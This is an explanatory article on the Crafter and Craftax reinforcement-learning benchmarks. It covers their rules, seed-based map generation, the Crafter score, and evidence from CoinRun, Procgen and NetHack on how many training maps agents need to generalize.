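# How Crafter and Craftax agents perform on unseen maps, and what this shows about goal pursuit

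## What are Crafter and Craftax, and what does a new seed change?

Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game for research on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The player explores a small world of grassland, forest, lakes and mountains, must eat, drink and sleep to stay alive, and can turn wood, stone and ore into better tools. Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, presented it as similar to the video game Minecraft but simpler and faster. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Craftax*, released two more games. Craftax-Classic is a rewrite of Crafter that runs about 250 times faster, and Craftax proper keeps most of Crafter's rules and adds many more.

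All three games generate a new map for every episode, which runs from the start of play until death or a time limit. Hafner chose this deliberately. In the Atari games that researchers had long used for the same purpose, almost nothing varies between plays, so an agent can get far by roughly memorising a sequence of button presses. Such a sequence is useless on a map with a different layout, so whatever a successful Crafter agent has learned must carry over from map to map. It might have learned something like pursuing a diamond and finding another way when the first is blocked, or it might have learned a set of habits, such as walking up to anything that looks like a tree and hitting it, that happen to work on nearly every map the game can produce. Telling these apart requires knowing exactly what differs between two maps, which depends on the rules and the code that builds the world.

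### The learning problem

Time in the games advances in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation (what the player can currently see), chooses one action and receives a reward, which is usually zero. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns observations, and any memory the agent keeps, into actions. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, who trained agents on both Craftax games, write the problem in the standard way as a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$: the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, the reward $R(s, a)$, and a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Training looks for a policy that makes the expected value of

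$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

as large as possible, where $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps from now. The discount matters in a game this slow. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value that Matthews and colleagues chose for Craftax, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its face value and one 300 steps away for about 5%. (The *return* that researchers usually report is the plain sum of an episode's rewards, without the discount.)

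The policy is normally a neural network that gives every action $a$ a score $z_a(s)$, and the agent picks actions with probability proportional to $\exp(z_a(s))$. Most Crafter and Craftax agents learn through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses a second network, the *critic*, to predict how much reward is still to come. PPO alternates between letting the agent play and updating the policy. Each update raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic had predicted and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. PPO also clips the updates to keep one lucky batch of play from ruining the policy. In the Craftax experiments, the clipping limit is a change of about 20% from an action's old probability.

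The critic is not needed after training, because the policy picks actions without it. The two can share part of a network, though. Zabounidis and colleagues use one encoder for both, so training the critic can shape the features that the policy receives.

### The rules of Crafter

The world is a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The agent's only input is a small colour image. The upper part shows the area around the player, 9 cells wide and 7 high, which is about 1.5% of the map. The lower part shows the player's health, supplies and tools. An agent without memory cannot tell where a lake was once it has left the image.

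There are 17 actions. Four move the player, one does nothing and one starts sleep. Four place things (a stone, a table, a furnace, a sapling) and six make things (a pickaxe and a sword, each in wood, stone and iron). The last, "do", depends on what the player is facing. It chops a tree, mines a rock, drinks from a lake or hits a creature. An action whose requirements the player does not meet has no effect, but the step still passes. The agent gets no list of which actions would currently work, so it has to learn to tell from the picture. Zabounidis and colleagues identify one reason this is hard. They show, with a proof for a simplified policy and with experiments on Craftax, that training lowers the probability of a rarely usable action in the many states where it does nothing, and that this also lowers its probability in the few states where it is needed, because the network uses shared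 parameters.

Players start with health, food, drink and energy at their maximum of 9. Hafner (2021) published the game's code alongside the paper. In release 1.8.3, the current one according to PyPI's *Crafter* page, an awake player loses a point of drink every 21 steps, a point of food every 26 and a point of energy every 31. If any of the three is at zero, the player starts to lose health. A player that never drinks dies within about 350 steps even if nothing attacks it. Zombies take two health points per hit, or seven if the player is asleep. Skeletons shoot arrows, and walking into lava kills the player at once. An episode ends when the player dies or after 10,000 steps.

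The game defines 22 achievements:

- collecting wood, stone, coal, iron, a diamond, a sapling and a drink of water
- placing a table, a furnace, a stone and a plant
- making each of the three pickaxes and three swords
- eating a cow and eating a ripe plant
- defeating a zombie and defeating a skeleton
- waking up after sleep

The first time an achievement happens in an episode, the agent receives a reward of 1. Repeating it brings nothing. The agent also loses 0.1 for every health point lost and gains 0.1 for every point recovered. These small terms cancel over an episode, up to the difference between final and initial health, so their sum always lies between −0.9 and 0. Dying therefore costs 0.9 at most, plus whatever achievements the player could still have reached. (Researchers also summarise the 22 success rates in a single "Crafter score", a geometric mean that gives extra weight to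 rare feats.)

Many achievements depend on earlier ones. The longest chain runs from wood to diamond, with these quantities in Hafner's code:

1. Collect wood from trees with bare hands. Five units are enough for the whole chain.
2. Place a table, for two wood.
3. Standing by the table, make a wood pickaxe, for one wood. It can mine stone and coal.
4. Collect at least five stone and one coal.
5. By a table again, make a stone pickaxe, for one wood and one stone. It can mine iron.
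6. Collect one iron.
7. Place a furnace, for four stone.
8. Standing by a table and a furnace at once, make an iron pickaxe, for one wood, one coal and one iron.
9. Find a diamond and mine it.

"By" means within one cell, including diagonally. If the iron is far from the first table, the player has to walk back or use two more wood to build a new one, so the sensible order of actions depends on distances that differ between maps. The chain is not easy for people either. Hafner recorded 100 episodes by five experts who had the instructions and a few hours of practice. They collected stone in all 100 episodes, collected iron in 53, made an iron pickaxe in 26 and collected a diamond in 12.

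Only eating a plant was rarer, occurring in 8 episodes. It requires few earlier steps but takes a long time. Each attempt to collect a sapling from grass has a one in ten chance of success, and the sapling then needs more than 300 steps to ripen. Any cow, zombie or skeleton that comes next to it destroys it. The sapling also stops growing when the player is 18 or more cells away, because the code freezes everything at that distance. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward for eating the plant is worth about 0.05 points at the time of planting.

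### How the game builds a map

Everything random in an episode comes from one number, the seed that starts its random number generator. The code computes a new seed for each episode by combining the episode number with an initial seed, which is either supplied by whoever runs the game or generated by the game. Each episode's seed is one of about 2.1 billion possible values.

The generator first produces smooth noise. The game-programming site Red Blob Games describes this as a common way to make two-dimensional maps. A noise function assigns a number to every location, and the map-maker turns the numbers into terrain. Neighbouring cells get similar numbers, so lakes and mountains form connected areas instead of scattered cells. Crafter uses several layers of a type called simplex noise, at different scales. The layer used to place mountains mainly varies over distances of around 15 cells,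 which is wider than the player's view.

The code then applies fixed thresholds to each cell in turn. The player always starts at the centre of the map, and cells within roughly four steps become plain grass, though noise makes the edge of this area ragged. Further out, cells with a high mountain value become rock. More noise carves caves and tunnels inside the rock. Coal then fills 15% of the cells in some zones, and iron fills 25% of the cells in other, rarer zones. Almost any rock cell that is still free has a 0.6% chance of becoming a diamond. Of the rock cells that remain, some deep inside mountains become lava and the rest become stone. Outside the mountains, a second value determines whether a cell is water, sandy shore or grassland, and in the wooded parts of the grassland one cell in five holds a tree.

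A second pass places cows on 1.5% of grass cells more than three cells from the player, zombies on 0.7% of open cells more than ten cells away, and skeletons on 5% of tunnel cells. During play, the game keeps adding and removing creatures, with more zombies in the dark.

Because of the clearing, the first image of nearly every episode is mostly grass, and the agent has to choose a direction with little information. Hafner's code also doesn't guarantee that a map contains a diamond. If 500 rock cells on a map are eligible, the expected number of diamonds is three, but about one such map in twenty has none. No policy can unlock the last achievement in the chain on those maps, so a diamond success rate somewhat below 100% doesn't necessarily mean the agent did anything wrong.

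### What the seed changes

| | Changes with the seed | Same in every episode |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Edge of the clearing | Central cell, full health, no tools or materials |
| Terrain | Where lakes, forests, mountains and caves lie | Kinds of terrain, and the thresholds that produce them |
| Resources | Positions, total numbers, distances between them | Odds per cell, recipes, which tool mines what |
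| Creatures | Starting positions, individual random moves | Health, damage and rules of behaviour |
| Appearance | Random grain in the image at night | The texture of every object |
| Time | | 300-step cycle of day and night, 10,000-step limit |
| Reward | | All of it |

A new seed changes where things are, but not what they look like, what they do or how much reward they bring. Trees always stand in grassland and diamonds always sit in rock. A tree looks the same on every map, and hitting it always gives wood. A fixed route would fail on a new map, and the agent has to handle new combinations of distances and obstacles. But the right response to each cue stays the same, so a policy that heads for grey terrain whenever it carries a pickaxe could do well on map after map without representing a diamond as something to reach.

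Two agents on the same seed start on an identical map with identical creatures, but once the agents act differently, the cows and zombies may move differently too. The creatures' moves come from the same stream of random numbers as everything else in the episode, and the player's actions affect how fast the game uses up that stream. Reproducing a whole episode therefore requires both the same seed and the same actions. EnvPool's *Craftax*, the documentation of a C++ version of the Craftax games, gives the same conditions for reproducing an episode. It also notes that full Craftax can generate different worlds from the same seed depending on whether the agent receives images or lists of numbers, so a seed identifies a map only within one version of the game.

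Researchers call a fresh map *in-distribution* when it comes from the same generator with the same settings as the training maps. A *held-out* map is one they use only for testing. Held-out maps are usually in-distribution, so they are new only in the sense of the table's first column. Changing something in the second column, such as the textures or the frequency of an ore, produces an *out-of-distribution* test.

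### Craftax-Classic and full Craftax

Matthews and colleagues wrote Craftax-Classic in JAX, a Python library that compiles programs for graphics processors, so thousands of copies of the game can run in parallel alongside the learning algorithm. They matched Crafter's dynamics as closely as they could. The achievements and the 17 actions are the same, but the terrain comes from Perlin noise instead of Crafter's closely related simplex noise, so the maps look similar but are not identical. The compiler also needs array sizes fixed in advance, so the game allows at most three zombies, three cows and two skeletons at once. Crafter rarely has more than that in view. EnvPool lists a setting named "always_diamond", which, judging by its name, ensures that every map has a diamond.

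A larger difference is the input an agent can receive. Besides images, Craftax-Classic offers a "symbolic" observation, a list of 1,345 numbers that encode what occupies each visible cell and what the player carries. An agent with this input does not have to learn to recognise a tree from its pixels, so results from the two kinds of input are not directly comparable, even on the same map.

| | Crafter | Craftax-Classic | Craftax |
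|---|---|---|---|
| Floors | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Size of a floor | 64 × 64 | 64 × 64 | 48 × 48 |
| Visible cells (width × height) | 9 × 7 | 9 × 7 | 11 × 9 |
| Actions | 17 | 17 | 43 |
| Achievements | 22 | 22 | 65 (or 67) |
| Maximum reward from achievements | 22 | 22 | 226 |
| Kinds of creature | 3 | 3 | 19 |
| Step limit | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Full Craftax borrows from NetHack, a notoriously hard dungeon game. Its top floor is much like Crafter's world, and ladders lead down from there through dungeons, mines, sewers, vaults, realms of fire and ice, and a graveyard with a final boss. The player can find a bow, learn spells from books, make armour, enchant equipment, and spend an experience point on strength, dexterity or intelligence after reaching each new floor. Some enemies can only be defeated in particular ways. A fire elemental, for example, requires magic or a suitably enchanted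 sword. With unlimited time to think before each move, one of the game's designers needed about five hours of play to complete every achievement in a single run for the first time.

Matthews and colleagues put the number of achievements at 65, but their own list has 67, and the maximum reward of 226 is the total for all 67. Basic achievements earn a reward of 1, and harder ones earn 3, 5 or 8. The designers originally gave every achievement a reward of 1, but agents learned to stay out of the dungeons because they usually died quickly there. The designers then set larger rewards for deeper floors to make the risk worthwhile, so if a trained agent goes downstairs, that partly reflects their choice of rewards.

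In Craftax, a new seed again mostly changes the layout, which is spread over nine floors. What the potions do also changes. They come in six colours, and the game reshuffles which colour has which effect at the start of every episode, giving 720 possible assignments, so no fixed reaction to a red potion can be right across episodes. To use potions well, an agent has to drink one, notice what happens, and remember and act on it for the rest of that episode. This is something like a rule change that the agent can discover only during play. The usual return is a poor measure of whether it does, because drinking any potion earns the single potion achievement, worth 3, and no achievement depends on choosing the right colour. Knowing the effects raises the return only indirectly, by helping the player survive and get further.

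## Do the usual scores test agents on maps they have not seen?

Crafter's standard protocol has no separate test on examples kept out of training, though such tests are normal in machine learning. Hafner gives each agent 1 million steps and counts achievements in the same episodes the agent learns from. For example, the success rate for iron is the share of all training episodes in which the agent collected iron at least once.

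Training scores in Crafter are useful evidence about unseen maps because every episode has its own map, and the agent starts each episode having learned nothing from that map. In most of machine learning, scores on the training data are poor evidence about new cases. If episodes last about 200 steps, an agent plays about 5,000 maps during a training run, each of them once. Two episodes share a map only if the game produces the same seed twice. With 2.1 billion possible seeds, the chance of any repeat in 5,000 episodes is about 0.6%.

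So each training episode also tests the agent on an unseen map, but only as the agent was at that point in training. In the earliest episodes, the agent acts almost at random. An agent that never found iron in the first half of its episodes and always found it in the second half would have a success rate of 50%, the same as an agent that found iron in every other episode throughout. Hafner wanted to reward learning from little experience, and Matthews and colleagues remark that Crafter has in practice become mostly a test of sample efficiency, meaning how much an agent learns per step of play.

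Hafner's return figures, unlike his success rates, cover only the last 100,000 steps of training. DreamerV2 is an agent that learns a predictive model of the game and trains its policy inside that model. Its success rates add up to 7.8 achievements per episode over the whole of training, while its return near the end was 9.0, even after the deduction for lost health. The human experts' score of 50.5% doesn't include an early learning period, because they had already practised for hours, so comparing it with an agent's score somewhat favours the humans.

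### The Crafter score

Hafner combines the success rates into one number with the formula

$$S = \big[(1+s_1)(1+s_2)\cdots(1+s_{22})\big]^{1/22} - 1.$$

Each of the numbers $s_1$ to $s_{22}$ is the success rate of one achievement in percent, from 0 to 100. This is a geometric mean with a small adjustment. An ordinary geometric mean would be zero for any agent that missed a single achievement, and adding 1 to each rate before averaging (and subtracting it at the end) prevents that.

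The score depends heavily on how success is spread. Suppose an agent unlocks 11 achievements in every episode and the other 11 never. The plain average of its success rates is 50%, but

$$S = \big[101^{11} \cdot 1^{11}\big]^{1/22} - 1 = \sqrt{101} - 1 \approx 9.$$

An agent that unlocks all 22 achievements in half of its episodes has an average success rate of 50% and a Crafter score of 50%. But a score of 10% doesn't mean that an agent does a tenth of what the game offers.

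A small increase in a low success rate can raise the score more than a larger increase in a high one. Raising the diamond rate from 0% to 1% multiplies $1+S$ by $2^{1/22} \approx 1.032$, while raising the wood rate from 90% to 95% multiplies it by $(96/91)^{1/22} \approx 1.002$. For an agent with a score of 10, the first change adds about 0.35 points and the second about 0.03.

Hafner's first results show how this can change the ranking of agents. The plain averages below are calculated from the 22 success rates Hafner lists for each agent. Rainbow is an older algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each action.

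| Agent | Plain average of success rates | Crafter score | Return near the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 23.5% | 4.3% | 5.0 |
| PPO | 21.1% | 4.6% | 4.2 |
| DreamerV2 | 35.6% | 10.0% | 9.0 |

Rainbow beats PPO on the plain average and on return, mostly because it collects saplings and fights zombies more reliably. PPO is slightly ahead on the score because it sometimes collects stone and, rarely, coal. Hafner considers it a merit that the score favors agents that explore broadly, but also cautions that agents train on reward, while the score measures something else.

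The weight on rare feats can make the score overstate how well an agent handles unseen maps. A diamond rate of 1% means success on about 50 of 5,000 maps, and those may well be the maps where iron and a diamond happened to lie close to the start. These successes count fully toward the score, although they are weak evidence that the agent could find a diamond on a typical map.

Later papers have also applied the same formula to different episodes. *EnvGen* (2024), whose agents train partly in variants of the game designed by a language model, counts only the final 1 million steps in ordinary Crafter. *CrafterDojo* (2025) tests trained agents for 100 episodes of Craftax-Classic and reports a score of 97.7 for one agent. Comparing that score with DreamerV2's 10.0 doesn't show which learning method is better, because the two scores also differ in the amount of training, the version of the game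 and whether they include early episodes, when the agent still plays badly.

A few researchers have run a separate evaluation alongside training. Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022) did so in *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game*, as a baseline for experiments in which they altered the game's objects. On unaltered Crafter, their PPO agent scored 10.4 in training and 10.3 in evaluation, and the two scores differed by no more than 0.2 for any of the six network designs they tried. A fully trained agent should score higher than its average over training, so they probably spread the evaluation episodes over training as well. The match suggests that the scores were recorded correctly, but it shows little about the agents, because both scores come from maps that were new to the agent when it played them.

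Anyone who repeats this needs a different initial seed from the one used in training, because restarting the game with the training seed replays the training maps in their original order.

### Can a map come up twice in Craftax?

Craftax training runs are a thousand times longer, at 1 billion steps, and Matthews and colleagues introduced a shortcut that could in principle give two episodes the same map. Because of how JAX compiles code for parallel copies of the game, the program can't build new maps only for the copies whose episode has just ended. Without the shortcut, it has to build one for every copy at every step and throw away the more than 99% it doesn't need. This wastes a lot of time, since a full Craftax map has nine floors.

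The shortcut is to build fewer maps. With 1,024 copies running, the program builds 64 fresh maps per step, and each copy whose episode has just ended takes a different one. Duplicates arise only if more than 64 episodes end on the same step. Matthews and colleagues assume an average episode of 200 steps, so that each copy has a 1 in 200 chance of ending at any given step. The number of endings $X$ then follows a binomial distribution:

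$$X \sim B\left(1024, \tfrac{1}{200}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[X] = \frac{1024}{200} \approx 5.1.$$

The standard deviation is about 2.3, so 65 endings would be about 26 standard deviations above the mean. Matthews and colleagues state that the probability is below 1 in $10^{10}$. A run of 1 billion steps spread over 1,024 copies has just under a million parallel steps, so the chance of even one shortage in the whole run is below 1 in 10,000. The binomial formula gives a far lower probability per step, around $10^{-48}$.

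The formula's weak point is its assumption that episodes end independently. All copies of the game begin together at the start of training, and players that never find water tend to die at around the same time, so more episodes could end at once than the formula predicts. This hardly matters for the scores, because if new maps ran short, two copies would start on the same new map at the same moment, and the agent would have learned nothing from it beforehand. Matthews and colleagues point out that play in the two copies would also diverge, because both the agent and the game act partly at random.

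Craftax's training curves, like Crafter's scores, therefore record play on new maps. Because they plot performance over time, the end of each curve shows how the agent plays after the most training, whereas an average over all of training would also include its early play.

### A separate test on 20 maps

Training curves are not a fair measure when researchers choose the training maps instead of using whatever the generator produces. Matthews and colleagues tried several such methods (a later section compares their results). One rearranged the terrain of its training maps, and its agents found diamonds in more than 30% of episodes on the rearranged maps but in only 7% on ordinary ones. To compare the methods fairly, they trained agents with each method ten times for 1 billion steps and tested the saved agents on the same 20 ordinary maps.

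Papers disagree on what to call these maps. Matthews and colleagues call them "in distribution" and contrast them with "hold-out" maps, which seem to be maps of a different kind from the training maps. *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) follows the same protocol but calls such maps out-of-distribution. In the usual sense of the terms, these maps are both in-distribution and held-out.

How much can an average over 20 maps tell? Yuan and colleagues give the reward on each map, which makes it possible to check. Their agents trained on ordinary random maps averaged 27.7 points out of a possible 226. The averages for single maps ranged from 19.3 to 33.7, with a standard deviation of 3.84. If the 20 maps are a random sample of what the generator can produce, the standard error of the overall average is

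$$\frac{3.84}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.86,$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.8 points either way, from roughly 26 to 29.5.

Training more agents does little to narrow that interval. Yuan and colleagues trained ten per method, but all ten played the same 20 maps, so if those maps are harder than usual, all ten results will be too low. Halving the error would take 80 maps. If two groups each drew their own 20 maps and tested an identical agent, their averages would typically differ by a point or so by chance. Comparisons between methods within one study are more precise, because a map that is hard for one method is often hard for the others, so part of the error cancels out.

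Yuan and colleagues also used the 20 test maps in *PACE* to choose the settings of their training methods, searching over replay buffer sizes, replay probabilities and a sampling temperature. The agents never trained on these maps, but the researchers picked the settings that did well on them, so the final results are probably a little too high. Testing the final agents on a second set of 20 maps would have fixed this with almost no extra work.

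Twenty maps are especially few for judging single achievements. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) reports a much larger test, in which one trained PPO agent played 10,000 new episodes of Craftax-Classic and collected a diamond in 35.0% of them. The standard error of that figure is about half a percentage point. With one attempt on each of 20 maps, it would have been almost 11 points. (The large test is precise about that one agent only. Another training run of the same algorithm might end up with a different rate.)

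### Does Crafter test generalization?

Hafner presents generalization as one of Crafter's main demands, writing that procedural generation "requires strong generalization". Agents can't rely on memorised routes. They also meet creatures and resources in different landscapes and at different times of day, so to succeed they have to recognise similar situations and ignore details that don't matter.

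Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, disagree, at least in part. They developed EDE, a method that steers an agent towards situations where its predictions of future reward are uncertain because it has too little experience of them. When they tried it on Crafter, they wrote that the game "does not test generalization to new environments", since the supply of training maps is practically infinite. What it does require, in their view, is generalization *across* the training maps, because an agent that had to learn each one separately would get nowhere in 1 million steps. (Their abstract still calls Crafter a benchmark for generalization.)

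The disagreement is easier to see in symbols. Let $q$ be the distribution of maps that the generator produces, and $G(\pi, m)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ on map $m$. What everyone cares about is the average over all possible maps,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim q}\,[G(\pi, m)].$$

An agent that trains repeatedly on $n$ fixed maps improves something else, namely

$$J_n(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G(\pi, m_i).$$

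An agent trained on a fixed set of maps can raise $J_n$ by learning where the diamonds are on those maps, which does nothing for $J$. The difference $J_n(\pi) - J(\pi)$ is the generalization gap, which a test on held-out maps is meant to measure. When every episode uses a new map, there is no fixed set to overfit. The agent's training results are then direct samples of $J$ for its current policy, so the gap is zero apart from chance, whatever the agent has learned. Jiang and colleagues describe training on infinitely many environments as purely an optimization problem, and training on finitely many as a generalization problem too.

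Hafner is right that a good policy has to work on unfamiliar maps, and an agent that collects iron on thousands of maps it has never seen has clearly learned something that carries over. But Jiang and colleagues are right that the protocol never compares familiar maps with unfamiliar ones, so it can't show how much worse an agent does on the unfamiliar ones. For the same reason, a low score may mean that the agent generalizes poorly or simply that it hasn't learned enough yet. Scoring equally well on familiar and unfamiliar maps isn't an accomplishment in itself, because, as Jiang and colleagues note, a policy that acts at random also has no gap between the two.

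The maps all come from a single generator, so a new Crafter map is an unseen sample from a familiar distribution. The part the player can see at any moment may hardly be new, because after thousands of episodes the agent has met many similar arrangements of trees, water and rock. Matthews and colleagues describe Craftax as a distribution of "meaningfully similar levels" that tests deep exploration. For wide generalization they point to XLand-MiniGrid, whose tasks differ much more from one another.

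To measure the gap that Jiang and colleagues describe, researchers must train an agent on a limited number of maps, so that it can benefit from memorising them, and then test it on other maps.

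## How many training maps does an agent need before it stops memorising them?

Since 2018, researchers have varied the number of training maps in several other games. Agents needed somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000 maps, depending on the game and the network, before they played new maps about as well as familiar ones. No published experiment appears to have tested this in Crafter or Craftax, so any number for these two games is an estimate.

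Researchers measure the generalization gap by testing the finished agent on both its training maps and held-out ones, with no learning in between.

### How an agent memorises

An agent trained on the same few maps can do well on them without learning much about the game. It can memorise a sequence of actions, or learn to recognise each map and repeat what worked there. Suppose one of ten Crafter training maps has a notch in the edge of the starting clearing, and iron to the west. Walking west at the sight of the notch leads to iron on that map, so PPO makes the agent more likely to do it. On a new map, a notch doesn't indicate where the iron is. PPO reinforces both coincidences like this and rules that hold on every map, because both lead to reward during training.

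As the number of training maps grows, a single feature of the opening view quickly becomes less likely to predict the direction of the iron on all of them by chance. Suppose the view has $K$ unrelated yes-or-no features, each present on half of all maps, and the nearest iron lies to the west on half of all maps. A given feature then matches the direction of the iron on all $n$ training maps with probability $2^{-n}$, so the expected number of features that do so is $K \cdot 2^{-n}$. For $K = 1{,}000$, that is about one feature with ten maps and about 0.001 with twenty.

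In practice, twenty maps are still far too few, because a network can combine many features to tell them apart and learn a separate response to each. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that agents trained on just one map of a game based on Zelda scored close to the maximum on it, but often scored lower than random play on other maps. Training on four maps improved scores on new maps only marginally.

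### CoinRun

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, made the best-known measurements with CoinRun, a platform game they designed for the purpose. The character starts at the far left of a map and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 maps, and another agent on an unlimited supply. They averaged each result over 10,000 episodes and repeated the whole experiment five times with new training sets.

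Some agents used a small network with three convolutional layers (layers that detect visual patterns), and others used a deeper one. Agents in a second game, RandomMazes, used the deeper network with a memory added. They had to find the goal of a maze up to 25 cells wide while seeing only the 9 × 9 cells around them. Each table entry gives the percentage of training maps solved, followed by the percentage of held-out maps solved.

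| Training maps | CoinRun, small network | CoinRun, deeper network | RandomMazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 | |
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 97.7 / 84.8 | 92.1 / 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 92.9 / 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 99.2 / 87.5 |
| 64,000 | | | 98.6 / 97.7 |
| 128,000 | | | 99.1 / 99.1 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 | 98.8 / 99.4 |

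With 4,000 training maps, the small network still had a gap of 12 points between training and unseen maps, while the deeper network had a gap of only 2. The small network's gap fell by 21 points between 100 and 4,000 maps, but 9 of those points came from worse play on the training maps, presumably because there were too many to memorise.

RandomMazes is closer to Crafter, since the agent sees a small window of a grid and has to remember where it has been. Agents also needed far more maps to generalize. The gap was still 12 points at 16,000 maps and disappeared only at around 100,000. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the need for memory makes generalization harder, and wonder whether a different kind of memory network would do better.

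More maps can also improve play on the training maps. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per map, the training score fell from 14.0 to 10.4 as the number of maps grew from 100 to 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited maps. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this improvement to an accidental curriculum, in which what an agent learns on easy maps helps it with hard ones.

In ordinary CoinRun, the coin sits at the far right of the held-out maps too, so these tests can't distinguish an agent that looks for the coin from one that just runs right. A later section describes what happened when researchers moved the coin.

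### Procgen and NetHack

A year later, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues extended the method to 16 games, called Procgen, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 maps. In almost every game, the agents strongly overfitted the small sets, and closing the gap between scores on training maps and unseen maps took as many as 10,000 training maps. Because testing many set sizes takes a lot of compute, they recommended 500 training maps as the standard test, which is near the point where agents begin to generalize. Many later papers therefore report the gap for only one number of training maps, so their results don't show how many are needed to close it.

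The researchers also trained agents on maps in a fixed order. Each episode started on the first map, and the agent moved to the next only after completing the current one, much as in an Atari game. In most games the agents became competent on the first several maps, though they rarely got past the twentieth. Their training scores rose steadily, but when the researchers put the maps in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing general.

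Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020), in *The NetHack Learning Environment*, ran a similar test in NetHack, the dungeon game from which full Craftax borrows. They trained agents to raise the game's score or find the staircase down, using limited sets of seeds, and tested them on 100 held-out seeds. Test performance rose with each increase in training seeds, and at about 1,000 seeds it was close to training performance. Küttler and colleagues conclude that this many seeds gave the agents too much variety to memorise.

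A threshold of 1,000 seeds is low for a game as complicated as NetHack, but the agents played only a small part of it. Even in the main experiments, with a new dungeon in every episode, the best type of character reached only the fifth or sixth floor on average, out of more than fifty. The threshold therefore applies only to the opening of the game, and agents might need many more seeds for deeper floors.

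A small gap between training and held-out scores can also mean that the agent plays badly everywhere. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) recommends reporting the score of random play on both sets of maps alongside the gap. In Heist, one of the Procgen games, agents trained on 200 maps scored 2.88 on held-out maps, while random play scored 3.15. Longer training raised the agents' score on the training maps to 6.94, about twice the score of random play there, but did not change their held-out score.

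In *Rogue-Gym* (2019), which uses a simpler dungeon game, a large PPO agent's score on new dungeons declined during training when it had only 10 or 20 training dungeons, but stayed level when it had 40. A level score means that further training did no harm, but the score can still be far below the training score, so 40 dungeons may not be enough.

### Why too few maps leave a game partly unknown

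An agent that had learned nothing useful should at least match random play on new maps, so agents that do worse need an explanation. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) offers one that applies even to games where the agent can see everything.

Their example is a robot that has to feed the otters in a zoo it has never visited, using a hand-drawn plan that shows where they live. It can follow the plan or look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. In the training zoos, following the plan works every time, because the robot has learned to read exactly those plans, so training favours this strategy. In a new zoo, the robot may misread the plan. If it reads fewer than 95% of new plans correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, but it was trained to follow the plan.

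The plan contains the full answer, so in the ordinary sense the task hides nothing. But a robot that can't read the plan reliably still doesn't know where the otters are. Ghosh and colleagues put this formally. Let $D$ be everything the agent experienced on its training maps. Many versions $M$ of the game are consistent with that experience, and $P(M \mid D)$ is the probability of each. If the starting assumptions about these probabilities are right, the expected return of policy $\pi$ at test time is

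$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\,[J_M(\pi)],$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is its expected return in version $M$. Playing a new map is then like playing a game that someone has drawn at random from this distribution without telling the agent which one it is. The standard name for a game with hidden information is a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call this one an *epistemic POMDP*, because what hides the answer is the agent's own lack of knowledge.

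In a game with hidden information, a good player tries something else when an action fails. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate this with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses its name until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. On training pictures, the best policy gives the right name at once. An agent trained with a standard algorithm learned to do this, but when it got a new picture wrong, it repeated the same wrong name at every step.

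Suppose the agent's experience makes "shirt" 90% likely and "coat" 10% likely. If it always says "shirt", then one time in ten it never finishes. An agent with memory can say "coat" after "shirt" has failed, and loses 0.1 points on average. An agent without memory has to pick each name $y$ with some fixed probability $\pi_y$. If $p_y$ is the probability that $y$ is right, its expected number of wrong guesses is

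$$\sum_y p_y\left(\frac{1}{\pi_y} - 1\right),$$

which is smallest when $\pi_y$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_y}$. Here that means saying "shirt" 75% of the time and "coat" 25%, for an average loss of 0.6 points. So memory helps most, and without memory some randomness is much better than none.

Keshari's results in Miner, another Procgen game, fit this account. When the trained agents sampled actions from their learned probabilities, they scored 5.93 on held-out maps. When they always took their most probable action, they scored 0.60, about half the score of random play. Keshari considers it plausible that the agents were repeating failed attempts, but did not isolate the cause.

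To test their account directly, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping subsets of the training maps, with a penalty for disagreeing, and combined them so that any action favoured by one of the four stayed likely. With 200 training maps, the combined policy beat PPO on new maps in three of four Procgen games and tied in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training maps, PPO's score on new maps fell during training until it was below that of the untrained, random policy, a decline the combined policy avoided.

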